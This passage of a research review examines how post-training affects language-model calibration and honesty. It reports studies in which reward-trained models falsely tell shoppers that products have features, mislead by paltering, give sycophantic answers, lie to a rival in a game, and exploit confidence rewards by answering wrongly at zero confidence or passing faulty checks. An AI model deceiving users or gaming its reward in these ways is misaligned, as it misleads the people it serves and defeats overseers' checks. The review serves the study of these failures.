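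Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) provide more evidence against supervised tuning in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They tuned three base models on three sets of instructions, each time with the ordinary prediction loss and with label smoothing, which sets the target for the right token at about 90% instead of 100% and spreads the rest over the whole vocabulary. The table gives the ECE on MMLU, first without smoothing and then with it.

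| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 / 0.094 | 0.096 / 0.028 | 0.071 / 0.014 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.113 / 0.073 | 0.050 / 0.012 | 0.038 / 0.016 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.343 / 0.125 | 0.341 / 0.020 | 0.353 / 0.016 |

The harm to calibration varies widely. Llama-3-8B is about as well calibrated after training on OpenHermes as some base models, while Gemma-2-2B is poorly calibrated after training on any of the three datasets. Alpaca again gives the worst calibration for the two larger models. Smoothing improved calibration in all nine cases and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The same paper reports that smoothing helped much less for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

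Smoothing brought the models closer to calibration, which suggests that tuning with the ordinary loss had made them overconfident. If that loss had brought them to their true probabilities, smoothing would have made them underconfident. Huang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the difference between the tuning data and the test questions. They use a bound under which calibration on unfamiliar data can worsen as a network's internal features become less varied.

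These findings don't refute the calibration theorem, which applies only where the model has reached a minimum of the loss on the text in question. Training three times over a few tens of thousands of examples approximates that condition poorly. The model can lower its loss on those examples by becoming more certain, without lowering its loss on other text. The image classifiers of 2017 became overconfident in the same way. Supervised tuning can thus cause overconfidence through too little text or the wrong text, which better data should fix. Reward training can also cause it, but because the objective itself favours certainty, more data of the same kind should not help.

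Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) come close to testing that difference in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained Qwen3-4B on seven benchmark tasks and tested it on questions from the same tasks. They compared supervised tuning, DPO and GRPO, a common reward-training algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt against one another. On four tasks, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen label. On the other three, the model wrote an answer, and they then asked it whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The last column below, AUROC, is the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

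| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised tuning | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

With the same training data and number of steps, supervised tuning on suitable text removed most of the miscalibration, while neither alternative did. This is consistent with the objective mattering once the text is suitable. It also agrees with the theoretical case for applying prediction loss to questions and answers in the chat format, although here the loss was applied after reward training instead of during it.

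The abstract of *Know When You're Wrong* says that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but both lowered ECE. Qwen3-4B had already been through reward training when its developers released it, so its calibration was already damaged when the experiment began. The experiment shows that more reward training failed to repair it. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and the model's already high confidence. Higher accuracy can't fully explain the drop, because on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GRPO left accuracy almost unchanged at 54% and ECE still fell from 0.255 to 0.191.

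The shared training data included the question of whether the model's own answer was correct, so the results don't show how well any of the three methods would calibrate such judgements on unfamiliar tasks. Tuning on the original worked solutions to GSM8K lowered the model's accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while tuning on correct solutions that the model had written itself raised it to 94.6%.

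The safest reading is that supervised tuning harms calibration when it repeats narrow data too often, and that preference training harms it even when the supervised stage went well. None of these experiments measures a well-calibrated model before and after a full-strength run of reward training itself. The large calibration losses in Gemma and Qwen2.5 are consistent with serious harm from reward training, but those comparisons don't separate its effect from that of the other stages.

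### Whether answer probability measures belief

All these figures use the probability that a model produces an answer as its confidence in that answer. This is natural for a base model, whose probabilities are forecasts of text, but after reward training the probabilities describe a choice of what to say. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50% isn't claiming that rain is certain, and a model that says "Paris" every time may not necessarily represent Paris as certain. On this view, an ECE of 0.53 shows that Gemma answers decisively but is little evidence of what it represents as likely.

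The objection is right that confidence can mean several things. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish token probabilities, confidence that the model states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in another, and in some studies of instruction-tuned models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. Users see only the text, and a model with extreme token probabilities could still tell them honestly that it is unsure.

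Asking the model whether its answer is correct doesn't avoid the problem. Kadavath and colleagues tried this on base models, which had no reward training. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability the models gave to "True" was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With twenty examples, calibration became reasonably good. The models' knowledge was the same in both cases, so the probability of "True" also depended on the prompt. Post-training adds another distortion, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are markedly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

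The best reply to the objection is that a single temperature restored calibration on three different tests. It could not have done so if post-training had cut the link between answer probability and knowledge. The probabilities must have kept the information about which answers were doubtful, on a stretched scale. The released Qwen3-4B's AUROC of 0.806 also supports this, since its confidence was far too extreme but usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. So answer probability is still evidence of what a model represents as likely, though the number itself may be wrong.

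Where adjusting the temperature is enough to restore calibration, post-training has changed how the model expresses its uncertainty and destroyed little of it, so the loss is less serious than it appears from the raw ECE. But stretched probabilities aren't always the only fault. For a yes-or-no question, changing the temperature never alters which of two answers has the higher confidence, so it can't change AUROC. Yet supervised tuning raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC on all three tasks where the model judged its own answers, including from 0.829 to 0.908 on TriviaQA. Either the original probabilities had lost some information that the network still held, or tuning taught the model something new about those tasks.

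The stretching matters to anyone who uses the raw probabilities, whatever the model represents internally. Xie and colleagues had a system look up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of answers that triggered a look-up only from 25% to 31%. Nearly 70% of answers therefore had a confidence of at least 0.9, although only 54% of all answers were right, and just 6% had a confidence between the two thresholds. After supervised tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so the system could reserve its searches for questions on which the model was actually uncertain.

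It is unclear how well temperature repair works on recent models. Kadavath and colleagues showed that it worked on a model from 2022, but later models have had much heavier reward training. Hu and colleagues object that the method needs labelled examples for each task and can't improve accuracy, but they give no results for it on Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5. Anyone with the weights could test this by fitting one temperature on one benchmark and applying it to the others. If the repair failed, it would be much harder to argue that these models have merely become more decisive.

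## Studies that compare what a model believes with what it says

Reward training could make a model less truthful by erasing its knowledge, or by leaving that knowledge intact but weakening its influence on what the model says. Keeping the prediction loss might prevent the first problem but do little about the second.

### False claims in a simulated shop

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to separate what a model believes from what it says. Their title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for whether it is true. They used 1,200 scenarios in a virtual shop, where a customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and insists on one feature, such as 8K resolution. The assistant's prompt lists eight features of each product, some marked "not specified". The customer can't see this list and has to ask the assistant.

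For a controlled comparison, the team wrote three versions of the assistant's list for each scenario. In one, the cheapest product had the feature; in another, it lacked the feature; and the third didn't include this information. This gave 3,600 scenarios. They chose the cheapest product because a customer would be most pleased to hear that it had the feature, so an honest answer would often disappoint.

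They then compared Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after reward training for customer satisfaction. Another language model recorded what each reply claimed about the feature. The table gives the percentage of replies that claimed the product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
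| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

After training, both models usually told customers that the cheapest product had the feature, even when their prompt indicated that it didn't. Llama-3-8B correctly reported a missing feature 62% of the time before training and 26% afterwards.

### The index of indifference

To estimate belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model separately whether the product had the feature, and told it to answer 1 for yes or 2 for no. The probability of "yes", read from the first token of the answer, counts as the model's belief $p$. The claim $y$ is 1 if the assistant told the customer that the product had the feature and 0 if it did not. Their Bullshit Index is

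$$\text{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief where the assistant claimed the feature, $\mu_0$ is the average belief where it didn't, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, $q$ is the share of cases with a claim, and $r$ is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose the model gives two products a 90% probability of having the feature and two others 10%. If it says that only the two likely products have the feature, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If it says that one of the unlikely products has it too, $r$ falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. If it says that one likely product and one unlikely product have it, $r$ is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would have an $r$ of −1 and an index of 0, because its claims would depend on its beliefs as closely as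 an honest model's do.

On the original test scenarios, reward training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues also found that training increased the frequency of claims most where the model's belief in them was low. They conclude that the model stopped being committed to reporting the truth, more than it became confused about it.

The conclusion is plausible, but the plot shows only whether the model's claims follow its beliefs. The paper gives no figures on whether those beliefs still matched the product list. The facts were also in the prompt, so the model only had to read a list to form a "belief". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about knowledge that a model learned in pretraining and has to recall.

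"Indifference" may also be too strong a word, because the index can rise even when a model's claims depend entirely on its beliefs. For example, a model might hold beliefs from 0.05 to 0.95, in steps of 0.1, about whether each of ten products has a feature. If it claims the feature whenever its belief exceeds 0.5, its index is 0.13. If it lowers that threshold to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, a larger increase than the one in the experiment.

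The figures for claims suggest that training made the models readier to claim a feature in general and also made their claims depend less on the facts, though they still depended on them a good deal. Before training, the odds that Llama-3-8B claimed a feature were about 52 times as high when the product had it as when the product lacked it. After training they were 21 times as high. For Llama-2-7B the ratio fell from 14 to 7. If the prompts within each of these two groups were alike, a reward that favoured the claim equally, whether true or false, would have multiplied the odds by the same factor in both groups at the optimum under a KL penalty, leaving the ratios unchanged.

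The index misses replies that mislead without a false statement, which Liang and colleagues call paltering. In one of their examples, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The trained model recommends the cheapest one, saying it "may" qualify, and praises its other features without mentioning that the list doesn't specify whether it has the filter. The team scored each customer's purchase from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. Paltering lowered this score by an estimated 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. A definition of honesty that only compares individual statements with beliefs would not count this harm.

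### The penalty these models already had

The models came from *RLHS*, an earlier paper by the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), and were trained with PPO or DPO. Both objectives contain a KL penalty but no prediction loss on pretraining text. The false claims therefore arose despite a KL penalty. Comparing models only before and after training can't show how much worse they would have been without the penalty, or whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the change.

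Mixing pretraining data into the reward training would probably not have solved this problem either. The assistant needed to read a short list and report it, and nothing suggests that it had lost the ability to read. Training on web text would exercise that ability, but it would not teach the model to tell a customer bad news.

Changing the reward did help. In the original training, a larger Llama model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations before being told whether the product was suitable. In the alternative, it was told what it had bought before choosing. The team tested a DPO-trained version of Llama-3-8B from each setup on 200 people. Right after the conversation, participants were about equally satisfied with the original version (3.74 out of 5) and the alternative (3.69). Once they learned whether their purchase met their needs, the regret rate was 64% for the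 original version and 23% for the alternative. Both versions had the same kind of KL penalty, so the difference came from the information given to the rater.

A KL penalty can still help preserve honesty when another part of training detects dishonesty. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found that a sufficiently strong KL penalty, combined with a penalty from a deception detector, can produce honest policies.

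### Truthfulness at each stage of training

The shop experiment trained models on a narrow task with a strong incentive to mislead. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) instead used general-purpose data from Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They first tuned four base models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, to imitate the preferred replies, then trained each model further with either PPO or DPO.

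The study measured truthfulness with a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Averaged over the models and the two methods, accuracy fell by about a quarter of its starting level. Most of the fall came in the first stage, supervised tuning, which uses the ordinary prediction loss.

That result counts against any simple claim that prediction training protects truthfulness. The prediction loss trains a model to reproduce whatever text it is given, and here that text was replies that people liked. The later KL penalty (coefficient 0.05 in the PPO runs) measured drift from the tuned model, so it couldn't have reversed the drop in truthfulness.

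The test can't establish whether the models had lost knowledge, because a model scored a point only if it repeated the correct option. The smallest base model failed to repeat any option about 8% of the time. Li and colleagues report this failure rate only for the base models, so part of the fall in scores could come from models following the format less reliably.

Two of their other tests suggest a change in how the models answer questions. When asked whether they agreed with stereotypes, the models went from agreeing under 40% of the time to over 80%, again mostly during supervised tuning. When asked whether various wrong actions were wrong, they went from mistakenly answering "no" 57% of the time to about 40%. A greater readiness to say "yes" would produce both the apparent moral decline in the first test and the apparent improvement in the second. Li and colleagues suspect that training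 on helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users.

Preference training raised TruthfulQA scores in the InstructGPT experiment, so it doesn't always lower truthfulness. The two studies differ in their models, preference data and scoring, any of which could explain their different results.

### Truth detectors before and after post-training

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside the network. As the network processes a statement, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that tries to predict from these activations whether the statement is true. The signal that probes detect comes from training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes separated true from false statements perfectly in a trained Llama model but performed at or near chance when the model's weights were random.

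In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe fitted on a base model still works after post-training. They used simple statements, such as "The city of New York is in the United States". For each model, they computed a "truth direction" by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. They fitted this direction on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table gives the percentage of statements the probes classified correctly for Llama-3.1-8B and for Instruct, Meta's fully post-trained version.

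| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct's own probe | Base probe on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translation | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Miscellaneous facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's probe came within four percentage points of Instruct's own probe on every set and did better on three of the six. It worked equally well on a version that had only supervised tuning. Adding the base model's truth direction to Instruct's activations switched Instruct's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding Instruct's own direction.

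The same methods can detect changes from post-training, which altered how the network represents refusal much more than how it represents simple facts. Du and colleagues found a direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction cut them only to 95%.

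This is good evidence that ordinary post-training doesn't erase such facts, but nothing in the prompts gave the model a reason to lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) examined a case with more pressure to lie. They recorded a model's answer to a science question, then asked again with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie.

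Probes fitted on other kinds of truth, such as definitions and facts about the world, were worse at recognising these lies in post-trained models than in base models. In the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the post-trained versions, it was 0.59 and 0.62 respectively. Post-training had moved the models' representation of these lies away from their representation of other kinds of falsehood.

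A probe fitted on examples of every kind, including sycophantic lies, detected those lies well in the post-trained 70B model, so the information was still present. A detector that still works on plain facts after post-training may therefore miss the falsehoods that training has encouraged. However, calling these answers lies assumes that the model doesn't believe them. The opinion of a user with a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence about the answer to a mathematics question, and a model that sensibly changed its mind because of it would be counted as lying here.

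### What would count as measuring belief

Researchers who infer a model's beliefs from its token probabilities assume that it answers their questions more sincerely than a customer's. Training that rewards telling customers "yes, it has 8K" could also change how the model answers researchers. The measured beliefs would then move closer to the claims, which would hide some dishonesty. Training could also make the model's answers to researchers more erratic, which would lower the correlation between measured beliefs and claims and make the model look more indifferent to the truth than it is.

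In the shop, a model could answer only yes or no, even when its list left the feature unspecified, so a probability of 0.5 could mean either that the model had no information or that it couldn't follow the question. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. Reward training also tends to push these probabilities towards 0 and 1.

If the number measures belief, it should stay about the same when a researcher rewords the question or swaps options 1 and 2, and it should predict the model's behavior in other tasks that depend on the same fact. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found single direct questions less reliable in weak models. The shop models were small, so these measured beliefs may be unreliable.

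Probes don't rely on the model's answer, but they assume that the researcher's label "true" corresponds only to truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that this assumption can fail badly. Gemma-2-9B played a game whose prompt stated a secret value, 0 or 1. The model earned reward for telling an ally the value and a rival the opposite, and it learned to lie to the rival every time.

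Reward training taught the model to lie without removing the true value from its activations. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, it scored an AUROC of 1.000. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, but it may have learned the answer the model was trained to give instead of the true value. The two are always the same with an ally and opposite with a rival.

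The same ambiguity affects the reassuring result of Du and colleagues. Their prompts led the model to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", and they read the activations just before that answer. A direction that represented only that the model was about to answer "TRUE" would also classify most statements correctly, transfer between models and change the answer when added to the activations. Testing the probe on a model that knowingly gives wrong answers would show whether it detects what the model believes or what the model is about to say.

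Good performance on honest examples can't show which reading is right. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes each classified every held-out honest example correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with a rival. The prompt's wording also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes fitted without an instruction didn't consistently work on questions about whether a statement was correct.

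Even a perfect probe shows only that an outside observer can recover the fact. Gemma's prompt contained the secret value, so the probe may have read a stored copy that didn't affect the model's reply. To test this, Jayabahu pushed the activations along the probe's direction, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers to the rival became truthful. Ying and colleagues likewise found that pushing a model along its most general truth direction made it slightly worse at favouring correct answers, though pushing it along most of the narrower directions helped a little.

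Jayabahu also tried a harder game, in which the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe could recover the value from the later layers of a Gemma model instructed to lie, and simple copying from the prompt is unlikely to explain this. But three attempts to use reward training to teach a model to lie selectively in this game failed. The clearest evidence that a model still represents the truth after being trained to deceive therefore comes from a case where it only had to copy the fact.

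## Trials of rewards that score confidence

In the shop experiment, better-informed raters reduced bad purchases while the KL penalty stayed the same. Researchers have tried a similar remedy for overconfidence. They ask the model to state its confidence in each answer and make the reward depend on how accurate that confidence is, instead of holding the model near its earlier state.

### How a reward can favour accurate confidence

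Suppose a model states confidence $q$ in an answer, and the outcome $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the squared gap $(q-o)^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so the Brier score, like log loss, is strictly proper. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.21 if its stated confidence is 70% and 0.30 if its stated confidence is 100%.

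A right-or-wrong reward gives no such reason for caution. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most benchmarks score answers this way, so guessing always beats abstaining. The alternative from Kalai and colleagues gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so a model gains by answering only when its confidence is above $t$. With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model that is 70% sure does better to abstain.

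A single threshold teaches the model only whether its confidence is above or below $t$. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that averaging this scoring over all thresholds gives a proper reward for stated confidence. If each threshold has weight $2(1-t)$, the average is exactly the reward that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had proposed:

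$$R=o-(q-o)^2$$

A model that states its true probability earns $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the two-answer example, where A is right 70% of the time, answering A with 70% confidence earns 0.49, answering A with certainty earns 0.40, and answering B with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

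Without the correctness term, a model can get the best possible reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. This gives a Brier loss of 0, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated at 70% confidence, has an expected loss of 0.21. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its ECE was 0, the best possible score.

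Adding a correctness reward solves this only if the calibration term isn't too strong. If the Brier term counts double, a model earns more reward by failing deliberately whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With log loss instead of the Brier term, the threshold is about 65%. Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen2.5-3B. In their HotpotQA test, the model answers questions about a set of paragraphs from which the researchers have removed some. DeepMath is a set of maths problems. The table gives the percentage of answers that were right.

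| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 61.1 | 19.2 | 33.1 |

Under the two faulty rewards, the model sometimes gave up and answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. On HotpotQA it did this more often on hard questions, where it lost proportionally more accuracy. However, the double Brier reward did almost no harm on another set of maths problems, so a reward can have this loophole without the model learning to exploit it.

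The hybrid reward has no such loophole in theory, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems fell by 20 points. Tan and colleagues' proof applies to the best policy under a reward, which a real training run may not reach. The hybrid also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, which may have made the model too cautious.

### Adding a Brier score to correctness

Damani and colleagues compared the combined reward with ordinary reward training on the Qwen2.5-7B base model. They trained one pair of models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 maths problems, and used no KL penalty with either reward. After reasoning and answering, the models trained with the combined reward analysed what they might have got wrong, then stated their confidence from 0 to 1. The last two columns show average results on other kinds of question, such as trivia, science and common sense.

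| Training | Accuracy, trained task (%) | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks (%) | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, HotpotQA comparison | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and Brier | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Base model, maths comparison | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
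| Maths, correctness and Brier | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration on the trained tasks and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also removed about half the calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, but the remaining ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 is still high. The combined reward improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks in two other models as well. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.20, compared with 0.48 when rewarded only for correctness, and Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.17, compared with 0.29.

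The model's stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, it had an AUROC of 0.69, while the ordinary model's was at the chance level of 0.50. A low ECE alone would not show this, because a model can achieve one by stating its average accuracy every time. The ordinary model stated high confidence almost everywhere, so it looked well calibrated on a common-sense test where about 90% of its answers were right.

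On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. They were far too high, but they ranked answers fairly well, so the model had retained some information about which answers were doubtful. On maths their AUROC was only 0.52, close to chance, so rescaling them could not have recovered a useful confidence.

Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from the effect of asking the model to reflect. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even when the prompt told it to skip the analysis. Giving a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" helped much less than the Brier term, with an ECE of 0.31.

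### Whether better calibration costs accuracy

Later researchers found a larger drop in accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trained Qwen3-8B on maths separately with each reward. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, the model got 42.5% right with the correctness reward and 32.8% with the combined one. The paper argues that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model because changes that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence.

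Much of that loss of accuracy may come from asking the model to state its confidence. The ordinary model averaged 60.4% on five maths tests when it only had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. The model with the combined reward averaged 56.5%, less than a point lower. On three programming tests, it did worse than the ordinary model each time, by 1 to 5 points.

The paper's own method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the stated confidence, so the model can't increase its confidence reward by choosing a wrong answer. The confidence target combines whether the answer was right with the share of eight attempts at the same problem that were right. This method reached 60.8% accuracy on the maths tests. Its ECE was 0.128, close to the combined reward's 0.139, so its advantage was mostly in accuracy. All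 of these tests resembled the training tasks, so they don't show how well the method works on unfamiliar ones.

Two later designs change where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses a Brier-based reward, but with confidence that the model states about both its reasoning and its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) takes confidence from a differentiable output instead of words, so training can adjust it directly.

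### Rewards for confidence without known answers

Reward models trained on human preferences can be biased towards high stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical answers and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models they tested tended to favour the high-confidence version, even when people had rejected the answer.

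They tried two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers people chose and low confidence on answers people rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the stated confidence, obtains a score $\hat r$ for the answer itself, and then uses

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

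where $\bar r$ is a running average of scores and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one.

The table shows average results across six tests of maths, science, common sense, professional knowledge, counting and popular misconceptions. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning. For the third row, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model for its confidence, but training used the original reward model.

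| Training | Llama 3 8B accuracy (%) | Llama 3 8B ECE | Mistral 7B accuracy (%) | Mistral 7B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 51.5 | 0.43 | 55.2 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward training | 54.1 | 0.41 | 55.7 | 0.40 |
| The same, asking for confidence | 53.8 | 0.46 | 55.4 | 0.41 |
| Corrected reward model | 54.4 | 0.37 | 55.7 | 0.33 |
| Corrected calculation | 53.6 | 0.33 | 55.1 | 0.35 |

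Both corrections lowered ECE with little change in accuracy. The training prompts were general instructions, so the gain extended beyond the tasks used in training. But the remaining calibration errors are large. On maths, the Llama model got only about 10% of these answers right without reasoning, and the corrected calculation still left an ECE of 0.80. AUROC stayed between about 0.52 and 0.56 on average, so the models mainly became less confident and didn't get much better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

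The formula may be part of the reason. It is linear in $s$, so the best confidence is 100% when the expected score is above average and 0% when it is below. It therefore isn't a proper scoring rule, and a model that maximized it perfectly would never state an intermediate confidence such as 70%.

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, go further and do without human preferences. Their method generates ten answers to each question and measures how far the probability of each answer token exceeds that of the next most likely token. It treats answers with larger gaps as better, trains a reward model on those rankings, and then uses it for reward training. The signal never compares confidence with correctness, so it can help only if the model's more confident answers already tend to be right.

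Self-feedback gave better results than ordinary reward training, but mixed results compared with the starting models. On GSM8K maths problems, a Qwen2.5-7B model began with 53.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.429. Ordinary reward training lowered accuracy to 46.8% and raised ECE to 0.512, while self-feedback raised accuracy to 58.6% and lowered ECE to 0.419. A model with 58.6% accuracy that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of 0.414. The small improvement in ECE therefore reflects better accuracy, and the model's confidence remained almost uninformative.

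Self-feedback did much better with Gemma 2 2B on easy science questions, where ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.051. The model was right 97% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of its original error. The rest was underconfidence, which a method that rewards confidence should reduce. Van Niekerk and colleagues trained on prompts specific to each type of task, so these gains may not extend to unfamiliar tasks.

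### What this implies about keeping the old objective

These trials suggest that calibration of stated confidence depends more on what the reward measures than on how close the model stays to its starting point. Leng and colleagues used a KL penalty in all their reward-training runs, with a coefficient of 0.01 or 0.05. Calibration differed between runs because the rewards differed, and it got worse when the model stated its confidence and the reward model gave higher scores for higher numbers. Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their trained model was much better calibrated than the base model.

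Training with the combined reward had to teach the model to state calibrated confidence rather than preserve an existing skill, because the base model did this poorly, with an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA. The combined reward also doesn't keep answer probabilities calibrated. In the two-answer example, the best policy always answers A and states 70% confidence. The probability of A rises to 1, as it does under a plain correctness reward, and the uncertainty appears only in the stated figure.

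*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that a right-or-wrong reward can't correct the probabilities a model gives its answers by selecting better samples. In many reasoning attempts from the same model, the final answer already had high probability, so training had no well-calibrated attempts to reinforce. Supervised tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data, although reward training improved accuracy more. Xie and colleagues got similar results, and both studies applied the prediction loss to answers instead of web pages.

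A predictive objective might still help with problems that confidence rewards leave unsolved. Damani and colleagues gave one model brief supervised tuning on worked analyses of uncertainty before training it on maths. Its ECE on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.18, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the extra stage. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Damani and colleagues suggest that a small KL penalty or more varied training data would also help, but tested neither. Neither they nor Leng and colleagues compared their rewards with a pretraining mix, so combining the two might still work better than a confidence reward alone.

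### What a confidence score cannot check

Confidence can be scored only against a known outcome. Damani and colleagues checked HotpotQA answers by exact match, and they kept only maths problems with numerical answers because errors by the automatic checker can destabilise training. Essays and medical advice contain many claims, some partly true, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that giving such a response a single right-or-wrong label discards important detail.

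A proper scoring rule also trains the model to predict whatever the checker counts as success, so it can't correct a checker that measures the wrong thing. If success means a rater's approval, and 80% of raters accept a popular myth, the model scores best by stating 0.8 confidence in the myth. A coding model that passes a faulty check with an empty test function could truthfully report that it is nearly certain to pass.

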